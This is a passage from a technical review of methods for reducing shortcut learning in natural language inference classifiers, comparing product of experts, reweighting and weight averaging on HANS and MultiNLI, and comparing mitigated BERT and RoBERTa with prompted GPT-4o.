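F1 scores are hard to compare with the accuracies in other studies, but here the accuracy can be calculated from the F1 scores for the two labels, because half the pairs in each part of HANS are entailments. Accuracy rose from about 52% to about 69%.

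Some of that gain may come from longer training. He and colleagues trained the ordinary BERT for four passes over the data and the mitigated one for eight. In later experiments that He describes in the talk, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI through longer fine-tuning alone. A fair control would train both versions for the same number of passes.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the network. With the same biased classifier, ESIM lost 9.2 points on MultiNLI, and a simpler network that ignores word order lost 13.4. Accuracy drops less when the biased classifier uses only the hypothesis. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, but the trained classifier still had problems with negation and numbers.

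### Giving more weight to earlier errors

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. If the shortcut is known, researchers can multiply an example's loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the biased classifier gives the correct label. The dogs pair would then have a weight of 0.2 and the bird pair 0.9.

Another version, called Just Train Twice, needs no biased classifier:

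1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Find the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier with extra weight on those examples.

The first classifier's errors should include many pairs on which a shortcut fails. They will also include pairs with wrong labels, which is probably why training on misclassified pairs did not help GPT-4o-mini in the experiment by Stacey and colleagues.

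*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared these methods on HANS, with three seeds each. The table gives overall accuracy and accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in each part of HANS. In the "consecutive words" part, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with the hypothesis "The lawyer danced". In the "complete phrase" part, the hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise, as when "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" is paired with "The artist slept".

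| Classifier and training | HANS overall | Word overlap | Consecutive words | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| BERT, extra weight on errors | 58.2 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 74.5 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 78.0 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 |
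| RoBERTa-base, extra weight on errors | 72.5 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

Training BERT with product of experts kept its accuracy on MultiNLI within 1.2 points of ordinary training. Giving errors extra weight during training lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a genre new to this classifier, from 80.1% to 75.4%.

Some of the gains on HANS come from answering "non-entailment" more often. Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on the entailment half stayed above 97% for every method except one that is not in the table. But their figures imply accuracies of about 95% for BERT with product of experts and 85% for BERT with extra weight on errors.

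Three seeds are also too few for results this variable. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. Welch's t-test on the published overall scores gives p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the three improvements in the table, but none stays significant after Holm correction for the four comparisons with ordinary training.

### Averaging two sets of weights

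Weight averaging takes place after fine-tuning. Each weight in the new model is a mixture of its values before and after:

w = (1 − α) × w(original) + α × w(fine-tuned)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, then with α = 0.5 it becomes 0.25. The researcher tries several values of α on development data and keeps one, hoping that a model partway between the two will retain most of what it learned about the task while losing less of its original ability on other data.

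The method suits models that can already do the task before fine-tuning. Researchers developed it for image models such as CLIP, and it could also work for a language model that gives its label through its ordinary output layer. It suits BERT less well because its classification layer has no useful weights before fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, averaging means multiplying the added weights by α.

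In Stacey and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the shifted sets by an average of 4 to 5 points. Weight averaging is meant to reduce this kind of loss, but it requires access to the weights, so it would have to be tested on an open model. Ravuru and Srivastava did not include it in their comparison on HANS.

### What the researcher has to know

| Method | Knowledge of the shortcut |
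|---|---|
| Product of experts or reweighting, with chosen features | Which features to use |
| The same, with the hypothesis alone | That the shortcut is in the hypothesis |
| Extra weight on an earlier model's errors | None |
| Weight averaging | None |

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for features. They gave GPT-4o MultiNLI pairs without labels and used it to generate 625 patterns, each written as a short program, such as one that checks whether the two sentences share more than half their words. Ten patterns remained after they removed duplicates, faulty programs and patterns with no reliable link to a label. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs so that a pattern was gone but the correct label stayed the same, and measured whether the classifier's probabilities changed. Nine patterns affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa, including word overlap and negation.

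The pattern most strongly linked to a label was a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. It had no significant effect on either classifier, but the test used only 27 pairs and had about 34% power, so this is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore the pattern. The search also can't find shortcuts that a short program can't detect, such as a writing style.

Product of experts and reweighting both need training pairs that contradict the shortcut. He and colleagues showed this by adding to SNLI hypotheses a word that indicated the label in training but was random in testing. When the word matched the label in 90% of the training pairs, ordinary training lost about 20 points of test accuracy, while product of experts never lost more than about 5. When it matched in all of them, both methods did no better than guessing. Larger pretrained encoders also depend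 on pairs that contradict the shortcut. In the experiments that He describes, they did not generalise to the challenge data after the researchers removed those pairs from training.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

A classifier that stops using a known shortcut may start using an unknown one. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this on six artificial tasks. They planted two shortcuts in each training set and trained BERT against only one of them, with five seeds. They measured a classifier's reliance on a shortcut as the probability that it gives the label the shortcut suggests, where 0.5 means no influence. These are the results for four of the tasks, before and after product of experts:

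| Task | Known shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Product of experts removed BERT's reliance on the known shortcut every time but increased its reliance on the hidden one. After this training, BERT followed the hidden shortcut completely on the two tasks it was worst at. Reweighting had similar effects, and the conclusions held for DeBERTa-large.

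In a second experiment with only one planted shortcut, product of experts raised accuracy on the number comparison from 86.7% to 95.2%. Accuracy on the pronouns changed little, from 50.3% to 52.8%. Mitigation therefore seems to help only when the classifier can learn the task but relies on an easier shortcut instead.

MultiNLI surely contains more than two shortcuts, and nobody knows how strong the hidden ones are, so the size of these effects does not carry over to it. Ravuru and Srivastava's results are a partial check on real data. Product of experts roughly halved the average effect that their verified patterns had on BERT, which is evidence against BERT simply switching from one of these patterns to another. BERT may still have switched to a pattern that their search missed.

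Models trained this way still did poorly on some other tests. He and colleagues also used a version of MultiNLI in which adding "and true is true" lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis. BERT's F1 for entailment there was 19.2 after ordinary training and 15.0 after training not to rely on overlap, negation and length. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, BERT with product of experts scored 23% to 30% on the three rounds of ANLI, still worse than guessing.

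### What mitigation does to the gap

GPT-4o, prompted zero-shot by Min and colleagues, scored 82% on HANS. The table compares that score with the accuracy of classifiers trained with and without product of experts:

| Encoder | Ordinary training | Product of experts | GPT-4o's lead, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, He and colleagues | 52% | 69% | 30 → 13 points |
| BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava | 52% | 64% | 30 → 18 points |
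| RoBERTa-base, Ravuru and Srivastava | 74% | 78% | 8 → 4 points |

Mitigation closed roughly 40% to 55% of the gap in each row, but a better encoder closed more. With ordinary training, RoBERTa-base scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS, and it is also more accurate on MultiNLI. The ordinarily trained RoBERTa-large in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments matched GPT-4o. These results come from older encoders, so they are weak evidence about how much mitigation would help a current model. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these encoders because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use.

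A gap on HANS may also be much larger than the gap on ordinary text with high word overlap. A talk by He compares HANS with high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. On the non-entailment pairs, BERT-base scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS uses sentence constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a classifier can fail on HANS because it hasn't learned those constructions as well as because it relies on word overlap.

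### Shortcuts in prompted models

GPT-4o may still rely on the word-overlap shortcut despite its 82% accuracy on HANS. Min and colleagues also gave it a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who does what to whom. Its accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. With the graphs, GPT-4o answered "No" (non-entailment) 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MultiNLI. Min and colleagues conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences and do not improve reasoning about meaning.

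Without the graphs, GPT-4o got about 5,400 of the 30,000 HANS pairs wrong. Accuracy could rise by 5 points with 1,759 more "No" answers only if at least about 1,500 of those errors were a wrong "Yes", the mistake that the overlap rule makes. GPT-4o's accuracy on the non-entailment half was therefore between 63% and 90%. RoBERTa-base with product of experts averaged 59% on that half, so GPT-4o was more accurate there too, but it may still have used word overlap some of the time.

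The prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers, which cannot distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions. GPT-4o's 91% on MultiNLI may therefore be a score on an easier two-label task, so its apparent tie with the best fine-tuned classifiers on that dataset is uncertain.

Worked examples in a prompt can introduce new shortcuts. A talk by He describes an experiment in which a feature such as a punctuation mark perfectly predicted the sentiment label in the prompt's examples. GPT-3 then did much worse on texts where the feature pointed to the wrong label. The effect was weaker when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0, when the feature predicted the label less reliably, and when the prompt had 32 examples instead of 8. GPT-3 is an old model, but the experiment is a reason to check few-shot examples for accidental patterns. Zero-shot prompts avoid this problem because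 they contain no examples.

### Paired tests

Aluguvelly used McNemar's test to compare retrained classifiers with GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs, but the classifiers had trained on the same changes that appeared in the test set. Min and colleagues ran BERT and GPT-4o on the same HANS pairs, but BERT had no mitigation training, and they report no paired test. Ravuru and Srivastava, as well as He and colleagues, trained mitigated classifiers but did not run a prompted model on HANS. GPT-4o's leads in the table above are therefore differences between scores from separate studies, and the discordant examples, which only one of the two models labeled correctly, are unknown.

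A direct comparison would require training RoBERTa-large with and without product of experts, using at least ten seeds and the same number of passes for both. It would also require running GPT-4o or a newer model, with several prompts, on the same HANS pairs and on high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. Reporting accuracy separately for entailment and non-entailment pairs would show whether either model had improved just by answering "non-entailment" more often.
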